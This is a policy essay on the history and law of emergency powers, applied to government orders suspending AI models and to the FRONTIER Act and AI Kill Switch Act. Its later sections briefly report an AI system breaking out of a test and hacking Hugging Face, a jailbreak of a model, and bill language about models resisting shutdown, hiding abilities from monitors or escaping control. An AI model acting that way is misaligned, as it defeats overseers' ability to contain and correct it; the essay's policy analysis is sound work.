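Published criteria matter most for public reason, because citizens can debate a rule before anyone applies it. A company can then argue that its model falls outside the rule, and voters can reject the rule at an election. Criteria alone would not stop a dishonest official from inventing evidence, so they work best with an inspector who can publicly report that the evidence does not meet them. With both in place, a suspension could rest on a secret test result and still be publicly justified. Under the June framework, officials keep both the criteria and the evidence secret.

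No remedy helps with an order that nobody knows about. VandeHei, who thinks cooperation between the companies and the government is sensible, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and keeps this regulation "under wraps". An inspector, a judge or a publication deadline can help only if officials must announce that they stopped a model, even when they cannot yet say exactly why.

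## Do emergency powers end when the emergency does?

Officials can announce and explain an order, open it to inspection, and still keep it in place long after the danger has passed. Almost everyone who defends emergency power says it should be temporary. Locke wanted the executive to act alone only until the legislature could meet, and Floyd requires an emergency to end as soon as the danger does. Six cases from Germany, the United States and Canada help explain when governments actually give up these powers.

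### Article 48 in Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president use the army and suspend seven basic rights if public order was seriously disturbed. He had to tell the Reichstag, the elected parliament, at once, and a majority there could cancel any measure he took. The article left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of its constitution more than 130 times, against armed uprisings and later against hyperinflation. These powers helped the republic survive both.

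Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, lost control over emergency powers in July 1930. It rejected a package of budget measures, President Paul von Hindenburg imposed them by decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a similar decree while there was no parliament to cancel it. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated government by decree because they feared that bringing the government down would help the Nazis again. In 1932 the president issued about 60 decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws.

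On February 27, 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, fire destroyed the Reichstag building. The government claimed that a communist uprising had begun, and the next day Hindenburg suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly "until further notice". The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Historians have found no evidence of a planned uprising, and most think that a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, set the fire alone.

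An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation cites Hitler's reliance on Article 48 as an example of a leader taking control by legal means, but warns against equating Germany's circumstances with those of other countries. Few democracies have simultaneously faced a depression, private armies and large parties that wanted to abolish elections. The constitutional flaw is easier to generalize, because a parliament cannot reliably check a president who can dissolve it.

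### The internment of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove anyone it chose from military areas. Congress then made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. The army said people of Japanese descent on the West Coast might spy for Japan or sabotage factories. It forced out about 120,000 of them, roughly two-thirds American citizens, and held most in camps.

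Fred Korematsu refused to leave when the army excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and he took his case to the Supreme Court. In December 1944, nearly three years after Roosevelt's order authorizing the exclusion, the justices upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need. On the same day, the Court separately ruled unanimously that the government could not detain a citizen it admitted was loyal. The army had announced one day earlier that it would lift the exclusion.

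The exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast continued long after the danger had largely disappeared. Japan lost the ability to threaten the West Coast at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, and in the spring of 1944 the secretary of war told the cabinet that the exclusion was no longer militarily necessary. A commission that Congress created in 1980 concluded that Roosevelt had delayed ending it until after the November election for political reasons. The commission blamed the policy on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

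Roosevelt's order stayed on the books until President Gerald Ford formally ended it in 1976. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because researchers had found that government lawyers had withheld reports contradicting the army's claims. Congress apologized in 1988 and paid $20,000 to each survivor. In 2018 the Supreme Court declared that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

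### Truman's steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman said a shortage of steel would endanger American soldiers and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized this. Truman told Congress it could reverse him, and Congress did nothing.

The steel companies sued at once. A federal judge ruled against Truman within three weeks, and on June 2, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills that day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days. Defense officials complained that the strike had badly hurt weapons production, but American forces in Korea did not run out of arms.

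Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote a separate opinion that judges still use to assess claims of presidential power. He sorted the president's actions by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the president has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and courts should presume that he acted lawfully.
2. If Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory.
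3. If Congress has opposed the action, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can prevail only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Jackson thought Congress had opposed the steel seizure, because in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. His test is also useful for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed that Congress had authorized his order, citing the 2018 export control law. If letting a foreigner use a model remotely is not an export, then at best Congress had been silent and Lutnick was acting in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight."

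Justice Robert Jackson, who had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, drew on the history of Article 48 of the Weimar constitution. He suspected that emergency powers would "kindle emergencies", because leaders who have such powers will look for occasions to use them. Raw Story's *Supreme Court justice's dire 1952 warning has come true* reports legal scholar Ben Diamond's argument that President Trump's second term has fulfilled this prediction.

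### America's standing emergencies

In the 1970s Congress discovered that the United States had been in a state of emergency since 1933, because no president had ended the emergencies his predecessors declared. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 canceled the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider ending it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property.

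The yearly deadline has done little to limit these emergencies, because the president alone decides whether to renew them. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took Americans hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency as a basis for sanctions. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports another renewal. Roughly fifty national emergencies were in force in 2026.

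Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes are unconstitutional, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override him.

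Critics on the left and the right describe the result in similar terms. In a chapter summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many of these powers "near-blank checks". *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argues that presidents have used them over the past decade to get policies that Congress would not pass.

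In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The United States had run a trade deficit every year since 1976, which makes it an unusual basis for an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). A lower court had blocked the tariffs in May 2025, but the government appealed and kept collecting them (Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*), so importers paid for about a year before they won.

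*A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that the Court claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". He decided what the statute allowed, but not whether there was an emergency. After the ruling, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Trump canceled tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the national emergency over Cuba. He also announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

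Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in the tariff case, has since criticized a situation in which "everything is an emergency" (Somin 2026, *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*).

### The telephone records program

The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on President George W. Bush's secret orders, to find terrorists inside the country. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a section of the Patriot Act that Congress had set to expire. Congress extended that section several times, though many members did not know how the agency was using it.

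Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013 changed this. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read the classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A majority of the board also thought the program was illegal, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 2015.

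The section was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Officials who wanted to keep any part of the program needed a new vote, and this time members of Congress knew what they were voting on. On June 2, Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection and let the agency request specific records from phone companies with court approval. The agency stopped using this narrower power within four years, and Congress let it lapse in 2020.

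The program's opponents won, but only after it had run for 14 years, and other surveillance powers from the same period remain. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, by the former federal judge Michael McConnell, describes executive power as having only expanded since September 11.

### Canada's nine days

In late January 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against Covid-19 rules blocked the center of Ottawa, and groups elsewhere closed several border crossings. On February 14, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, saying the blockades threatened Canada's economy and security. It banned certain gatherings, required tow-truck companies to help the police, and had banks freeze about 280 accounts without a court order.

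The government was using the Emergencies Act for the first time. Parliament had passed it in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which Canada had used to intern citizens of Japanese descent and, in 1970, to arrest hundreds of people without charge after two kidnappings in Quebec. Under the new law, a public order emergency lasts 30 days unless extended, Parliament can cancel it, and a public inquiry must follow.

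The House of Commons approved the declaration on February 21. Police had cleared Ottawa by then, and the government gave up its powers on February 23, while the Senate was still debating them.

The inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether the government had been entitled to act. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, reluctantly concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though he thought reasonable people could differ. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated the right to free expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in January 2026. The rulings came too late to help anyone whose account the banks had frozen, but they will make it harder for a future government to declare an emergency on similar grounds.

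### What studies of many countries have found

Six famous cases may not be typical. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared the emergency provisions in national constitutions with what governments do in emergencies. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, about 70 percent of countries had such provisions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 percent have had them since 2000. Constitutions now also list more conditions that justify an emergency.

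Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, asked whether these provisions save lives. They used up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in a year with a natural disaster, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the extra powers a government gains in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. In simplified form, they estimated

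ln(deaths) = α + β × ln(people affected) + γ × powers + other factors

where the other factors included income, population and type of government. If extra powers save lives, γ should be negative. Their estimate was +0.807, with a standard error of 0.296. A typical difference between two constitutions, one standard deviation, is 0.183 on the scale, which goes with about 16 percent more deaths in a disaster of the same size.

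Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But if governments were abusing emergency powers, the extra deaths should be concentrated where they had declared an emergency, and the researchers found no significant difference between disasters with and without a declaration. Countries with permissive constitutions may instead be worse governed in ways the study did not measure.

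The evidence is mixed. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) studied how quickly civil liberties and institutions recovered after 850 emergencies. Many countries returned to normal very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) classed 115 of 853 emergencies, about one in seven, as unlawful because the government broke the rules for declaring them, exceeded its powers or let them run past the legal limit. Political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

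*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with data from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which collects the judgments of thousands of country experts. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 59 percent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the choice of method.

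A 75 percent increase is smaller than it may sound, because democracies rarely decline in any given year. If the risk in an ordinary year were 2 percent, it would rise to 3.5 percent. But Lührmann and Rooney reported in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that when an emergency coincided with serious decline, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed. They gave the example of Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and fired more than 140,000.

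### What Covid-19 added

The pandemic was a rare chance to compare governments facing the same danger at almost the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tracked emergency declarations in 158 countries day by day. They found that governments were much more likely to declare an emergency if doing so gave them more power under their constitution, and that hospital capacity made no measurable difference.

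Governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when more people were infected, so Bjørnskov and Voigt went beyond their figures in concluding that governments had acted as "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. In their data, governments that had declared an emergency were also no more likely than others to take action against journalists, although they wrote that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. The clearest difference was among autocracies, where 52 percent of those with strong emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of those with weak ones.

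*Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) found no significant link between a country's Covid-19 deaths and its decision to declare an emergency. Many governments declared one before the disease had spread locally, in order to prepare, so the lack of a link doesn't prove bad faith. Governments were also more likely to declare an emergency when their neighbors had, and when their institutions were between democracy and autocracy.

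Strong democracies may be less safe than earlier work suggests. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that countries with a better rule of law were at higher risk. One possible reason is that governments bound by detailed rules can break the law in more ways. The law professors Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg were more hopeful, arguing in 2021 that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders in many countries.

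### Why cause is hard to separate from circumstance

A coup attempt, a war or a financial collapse can weaken a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency, so democratic decline and emergency declarations would be correlated even if the declarations did no harm. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) compares an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. The paper takes economic development and inequality into account, but no list of such factors can capture everything that makes a country unstable.

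Causation may also run the other way, since leaders who already intend to dismantle democracy have a motive to declare an emergency. If they could not, they might find another method. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* distinguishes three ways terrorism could lead to democratic decline, through emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression, and angrier, more populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more. If so, even a perfect emergency law would prevent only part of the decline.

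Researchers who count formal declarations also miss the emergencies that governments never declare. By not declaring an emergency, governments can skip the deadlines and votes that come with a declaration. India imposed a nationwide Covid-19 lockdown through executive orders alone, and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency. The June directive against Anthropic would not appear in these studies either, because Lutnick used an export control law.

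These problems make it hard to say how much harm an emergency declaration does. They do less to weaken the finding that emergency powers last longer when the people who hold them benefit more from them and decide when they end, because the individual cases show how this happens.

### Why some powers ended

Four things might plausibly bring an emergency power to an end, and the six cases had them in different combinations.

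| Case | Did the danger visibly end? | Was there a fixed expiry? | Did a court rule in time? | Was there an independent inquiry? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48 decree of 1933 | No | No | No | No | 12 years |
| Japanese American internment | Yes, years before release | No | No | Yes, about 40 years later | About 3 years |
| Steel seizure | No | No | Yes | No | 55 days |
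| US national emergencies | Sometimes | Yearly, but the president can renew | Only on particular powers | No | Often decades |
| Telephone records | No | Yes, but Congress extended it | No | Yes | 14 years |
| Canada's emergency | Yes | 30 days | No | Yes, within a year | 9 days |

In Canada, it helped that anyone could see the trucks had gone. But a visible end to the danger is not enough by itself. The hostages in Tehran have been free for more than 45 years, and the national emergency declared over them is still in force. Japanese Americans also remained in the camps after the US victory at Midway. A visible end gives critics a strong argument, but someone must have the power to act on it.

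A fixed expiry works only if the person using the power cannot extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president's emergency powers lapse after a year unless he renews them, so he signs a renewal. The Patriot Act's deadline was better because extending it required a vote of Congress, but legislators kept renewing a surveillance program they did not understand. The deadline became effective because Snowden made the program public.

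Courts were most useful when they were fast. The steel companies won in 55 days because they had money and lawyers, the facts were public, and Congress had not authorized the seizure. In *Korematsu*, the justices deferred to military claims that they could not test. By the time the tariff ruling came, importers had been paying the tariffs for a year. A company ordered to withdraw an AI model may lose its lead in weeks, so a ruling that takes a year would do little to help it.

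Inquiries come too late to end most emergencies, but they affect the next one. At the Canadian inquiry, ministers had to testify in public about why they had acted. The commission on internment helped Congress decide that the government owed the victims money. Officials who know an independent judge will read their messages may also be more careful with their claims.

*Permanent Emergency* traces part of the problem to constitutions themselves, which cover declaring emergencies much more thoroughly than ending them. Political blame adds to the problem. If an official ends an emergency and an attack follows, everyone will know who ended it, but if he keeps an unnecessary emergency going, the harm is spread thinly over many people. A prudent official will therefore renew the emergency even if he thinks the danger has passed.

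Some emergency powers remain after the emergency formally ends. France declared a state of emergency after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Before it ended two years later, parliament put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Defenders can say that this is how a democracy should deal with a lasting threat. Critics answer that parliament would never have considered such powers without the emergency.

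### An emergency without a visible end

Some dangers from AI do end, as the blockade in Ottawa did. If a model can break into hospital software through a particular flaw, the emergency is over when hospitals have fixed the flaw, and officials can check whether they have.

The broader danger has no clear end. No surrender ended the threat of terrorism after September 11, and nobody will be able to announce that AI can no longer cause harm. Each new model may be stronger than the last, so each release would renew an emergency defined as "frontier models can carry out serious cyberattacks", even if hospitals and banks had fixed every flaw that earlier models found.

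If officials suspend a model and a year passes without an attack, they can say the suspension worked, while the company can say there was never any danger. The board that studied the phone records program got around this problem by examining what the records had added to particular investigations. Reviewers of an AI order could similarly ask which flaws people fixed during the suspension, or whether attackers simply used another model.

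The longer a danger is likely to last, the weaker the case for leaving it to emergency orders. People who fear losing control of AI may object that a permanent danger needs a permanent power. It may need permanent rules, but legislatures can make those through ordinary law. The United States has had strict laws on nuclear weapons since 1946, which Congress passed and can amend. Governments manage the everyday dangers of aviation with licenses and inspections.

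Public reason supports the same conclusion on different grounds, because officials need a reason that holds on the day they renew an order. A June test showing that hospitals were vulnerable does not justify renewing an order in December, after the hospitals have had six months to repair their systems.

Lutnick's directive of June 2026 ended after 18 days, which compares well with most of the cases above. But Anthropic's promises to give officials early access to future models outlasted it and have no publicly known expiry date. These commitments may be sensible, but Anthropic made them under pressure and Congress never voted on them. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* warns, based on experience in fragile states, that surveillance powers adopted to fight terrorism drift toward political monitoring. Early access could drift similarly, from testing models for hacking ability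 to checking what they tell people about the government.

Frazier (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Jackson feared that leaders would exaggerate emergencies to gain power, but Frazier's concern applies even to sincere officials, because a forecast of catastrophe can seem to justify acting now.

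Acting early is sometimes right. Many governments declared Covid-19 emergencies before the virus had spread locally, and some probably saved lives by preparing. They could see it killing people in Italy and could estimate when it would reach them. An official who acts on a weakness that testing has confirmed, and that attackers are likely to exploit within weeks, is in a similar position. But an official who declares an emergency because superintelligence may arrive someday has no date to prepare for and no way of knowing when to end the emergency.

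Even supporters of strong action on AI have reason to take Frazier's warning seriously. If officials call every powerful new model an emergency, citizens will learn to ignore the word, and the government will find it harder to persuade hospitals, companies and voters to act quickly when it later has solid evidence of an attack.

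## Emergency laws written in advance

Officials often decide what counts as an emergency while one is already under way. A legislature can define emergencies in advance and specify who may act, on what evidence and for how long. Many legal scholars hold that an emergency power is legitimate only if a free legislature authorized and limited it before anyone needed it.

Legislators who write an emergency law in advance, in a calm year, can listen to its opponents, and they do not know who will use the power or against whom. Democrats and Republicans drafting a bill in 2026 would each have to imagine a secretary from the other party signing the orders. West Germany added emergency rules to its constitution in 1968, after years of protest from people who remembered Weimar's Article 48. Under those rules parliament, not the chancellor, normally declares that the country is under attack, and it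 needs a two-thirds vote. Parliament can end the emergency at any time, and the government may not obstruct the constitutional court. Germany has never used these rules.

### Rossiter's conditions

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought a democracy in serious danger had to concentrate power for a while. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) gives the fullest list of conditions for doing so, eleven in all. His model was the Roman Republic, where a consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator who served for no more than six months.

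Three conditions apply to creating emergency power. Concentrating power must be indispensable to saving the state and its constitution, the people who will hold the power must not decide to create it, and there must be a specific provision for ending it. Five conditions apply while the power is in use. Officials must follow legal requirements, restrict rights no more than the crisis demands, make no permanent changes, include every group that wants to defend the constitution, and remain answerable for everything they do. The last three apply to ending the power. Someone who does not hold it must decide when it ends, it must not outlast the crisis, and the country must return as completely as possible to its earlier condition.

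American law mostly does not follow Rossiter's rule that those who hold emergency power should not decide when it begins and ends, since the president both declares national emergencies and renews them. Rossiter himself made an exception for Lincoln, who had assumed emergency power on his own authority but, in Rossiter's view, had no alternative. He ended the book by declaring that no sacrifice is too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". That claim is dangerous because someone must enforce the conditions on emergency power, and a leader with concentrated power may refuse to give it back.

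### Ackerman's rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed limiting how long emergency powers last by requiring larger majorities to extend them over time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the September 11 attacks, he would let the president act alone only for the week or two that Congress needs to meet and vote. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Ackerman adapted the idea from South Africa's constitution, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones. He would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

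Under Ackerman's rule, an emergency ends by default, and the people who doubt it gain more power over time to end it. In December 2005, the House of Representatives voted 251 to 174 to renew expiring parts of the Patriot Act. That 59 percent majority would have fallen short of his 60 percent threshold, and well short of the 80 percent he would require after four years.

Under Ackerman's scheme, however, a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency while the danger continued. Ackerman thought that in a desperate situation almost all legislators would vote to extend the emergency, but those who distrust the president may not. His scheme also suits broad powers, such as detention without charge, better than an order about one AI model. If legislators voted on a single company every two months, its competitors would have a reason to lobby them.

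### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it is a mistake to write broad emergency powers into law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he argues that when legislators and judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, the change outlasts the crisis. He would keep the ordinary law strict. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must admit publicly that it was illegal and ask for ratification. The legislature can then pass or refuse to pass a law protecting him from punishment, a jury can acquit or convict him, and voters can reelect him or vote him out. Gross hopes that officials who cannot know the outcome in advance will break the law only when they must.

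Lincoln came close to this in 1861. After the attack on Fort Sumter he enlarged the army and navy and spent money without waiting for Congress. On July 4 he told Congress that he had taken these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", because he thought the public demanded them. Congress approved his military measures in August.

Under Gross's model, a commerce secretary with no statutory power could stop an AI model overnight, provided he told the country the next morning that he had broken the law and asked Congress to judge him. In June 2026, Howard Lutnick instead claimed that an export law covered his directive to Anthropic, published no reasons and asked nobody to ratify it.

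Few officials would admit to breaking the law if a government lawyer could find a statute that arguably covered them. The public may also forgive too easily when the victims are few or unpopular. In 1942, for example, most Americans approved of removing Japanese residents from the Pacific coast. Gross's model is most useful for a danger that no legislature has foreseen. It is a poor substitute for a statute on AI, because Congress already knows about the problem and has bills before it.

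### Lazar on ordinary values in an emergency

Rossiter and Gross both assume that an emergency suspends something, whether normal democracy or obedience to law. The Canadian political theorist Nomi Lazar rejects this assumption in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009). She argues that people always value order and safety as well as liberty, and that an emergency changes how much weight each carries.

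When health officers quarantine a traveler during an epidemic, public safety outweighs his freedom to go home, but his freedom still counts. Officials therefore owe him decent food, a prompt test and release as soon as he is no longer a danger. If his freedom had been suspended, they would owe him none of this. On Lazar's account, officials also remain accountable throughout, because ordinary morality never stops applying. She trusts informal checks, such as objections from colleagues and persistent questions from the press, more than Rossiter does.

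Lazar's account fits the suspension of an AI model well. A company's interest in selling its product still matters when hospitals are in danger, so the government should choose the shortest suspension that protects the hospitals. But she offers no rule for how much the balance between interests may shift in an emergency, and a frightened official can always claim that safety now outweighs everything else. A legislature that accepts her view still needs to write deadlines and standards into law.

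### When legal limits are only words

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus warns that written limits may not restrain officials. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006) he describes "legal black holes", where the law does not constrain officials at all, and "grey holes", where legal constraints exist but are too weak to matter. He thinks grey holes are worse, because the government can do as it likes while claiming to have followed the law.

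Written limits on emergency powers can fail if courts do not enforce them, as happened in wartime Britain. Regulation 18B let the home secretary detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile associations. The government detained Robert Liversidge under it in 1940, and he asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges held that it was enough for the home secretary to think he had reasonable cause, so the courts would not check whether he did. Lord Atkin dissented, accusing his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive".

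American law has a similar weak point. Judges usually ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that they can apply this test strictly in normal times and loosely in emergencies. Vermeule thinks this is unavoidable, but Dyzenhaus disagrees and wants judges and specialized tribunals to insist on seeing real evidence. He thinks a legal limit has substance if a reviewer can examine and reject the official's reasons.

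### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced on July 23. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private inspectors to assess the largest AI developers. Its emergency provision, Section 8, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

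The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon in ways that are not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

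The secretary can start with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgment. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. He may renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

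The company can ask for a hearing within 10 days and must get a decision within 30 days of asking. The secretary must hand over all the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That requirement gives the limit some of the substance that Dyzenhaus wants. In the terms used for disputed forecasts, "adequate evidence" is closer to the negative consensus view than to a demand that experts agree. The order must also state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets those conditions.

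Other provisions are weaker. The secretary may choose the hearing officer, and no court can review the evidence for a provisional order until he issues a final one. A federal court in Washington can then review both orders, but the court may overturn the final order only if that order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard Vermeule considers adjustable. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but he does not have to publish provisional orders.

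The definition of "imminent" also has a gap, because an imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the harm itself to be near. A model on sale today that might help someone cause mass deaths in three years arguably poses a present risk. Judges might still give "imminent" its everyday meaning, but Congress could avoid the doubt by requiring that the harm could occur before ordinary procedures can respond.

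Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made the June directive harder to issue but perhaps not impossible. Lutnick cited the danger that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence, and a later official could also cite a ground other than imminent catastrophic risk.

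Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" while noting that it still had flaws, according to Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, whereas the government could act only on large dangers. This difference is defensible because a report burdens a company much less than a suspension does, but officials might see a series of small escapes and have no emergency power to respond.

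In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still before two House committees. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. The sponsors updated the bill in November, adding an Office of AI Security, penalties for near misses and guaranteed access for inspectors inside the companies, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Congress has not passed the bill.

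### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is shorter and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

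Requiring an incident protects well against pure speculation, because the secretary has to point to something that happened. But it could force the government to wait for deaths before acting if criminals were using a model that otherwise behaved normally. A law with this requirement would not have covered the June jailbreak of Fable, because nobody had reported an attack.

The "kill switch" bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. In July an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models was unreleased. The government could argue that the bill's exemption for controlled tests stopped applying when the models got out. OpenAI could answer that the exemption covers everything that began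 as a test, and that the bill applies only to technology a company offers to others.

After an order, the company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and he would have five days to answer. If he did not answer, the request would count as refused. The bill improves on the FRONTIER Act by letting the company go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for a second order. But the shutdown would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report to Congress, with no deadline, and would not have to give the public an explanation. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

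Critics fear that officials could use the power as a political weapon. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the power would belong to an administration that has spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. A time limit and published reasons would not remove this worry, but without them voters would have little chance of noticing abuse. Congress has not passed the bill, and Lieu has said he is also planning a stricter one on pre-release checks.

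### Other American proposals

Anthropic had asked for a statute after the June directive, and in October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Going to court first could delay the response to an attack already under way, unless a judge could hear the case within hours. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, partly because evaluators would need no license. Anthropic said the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

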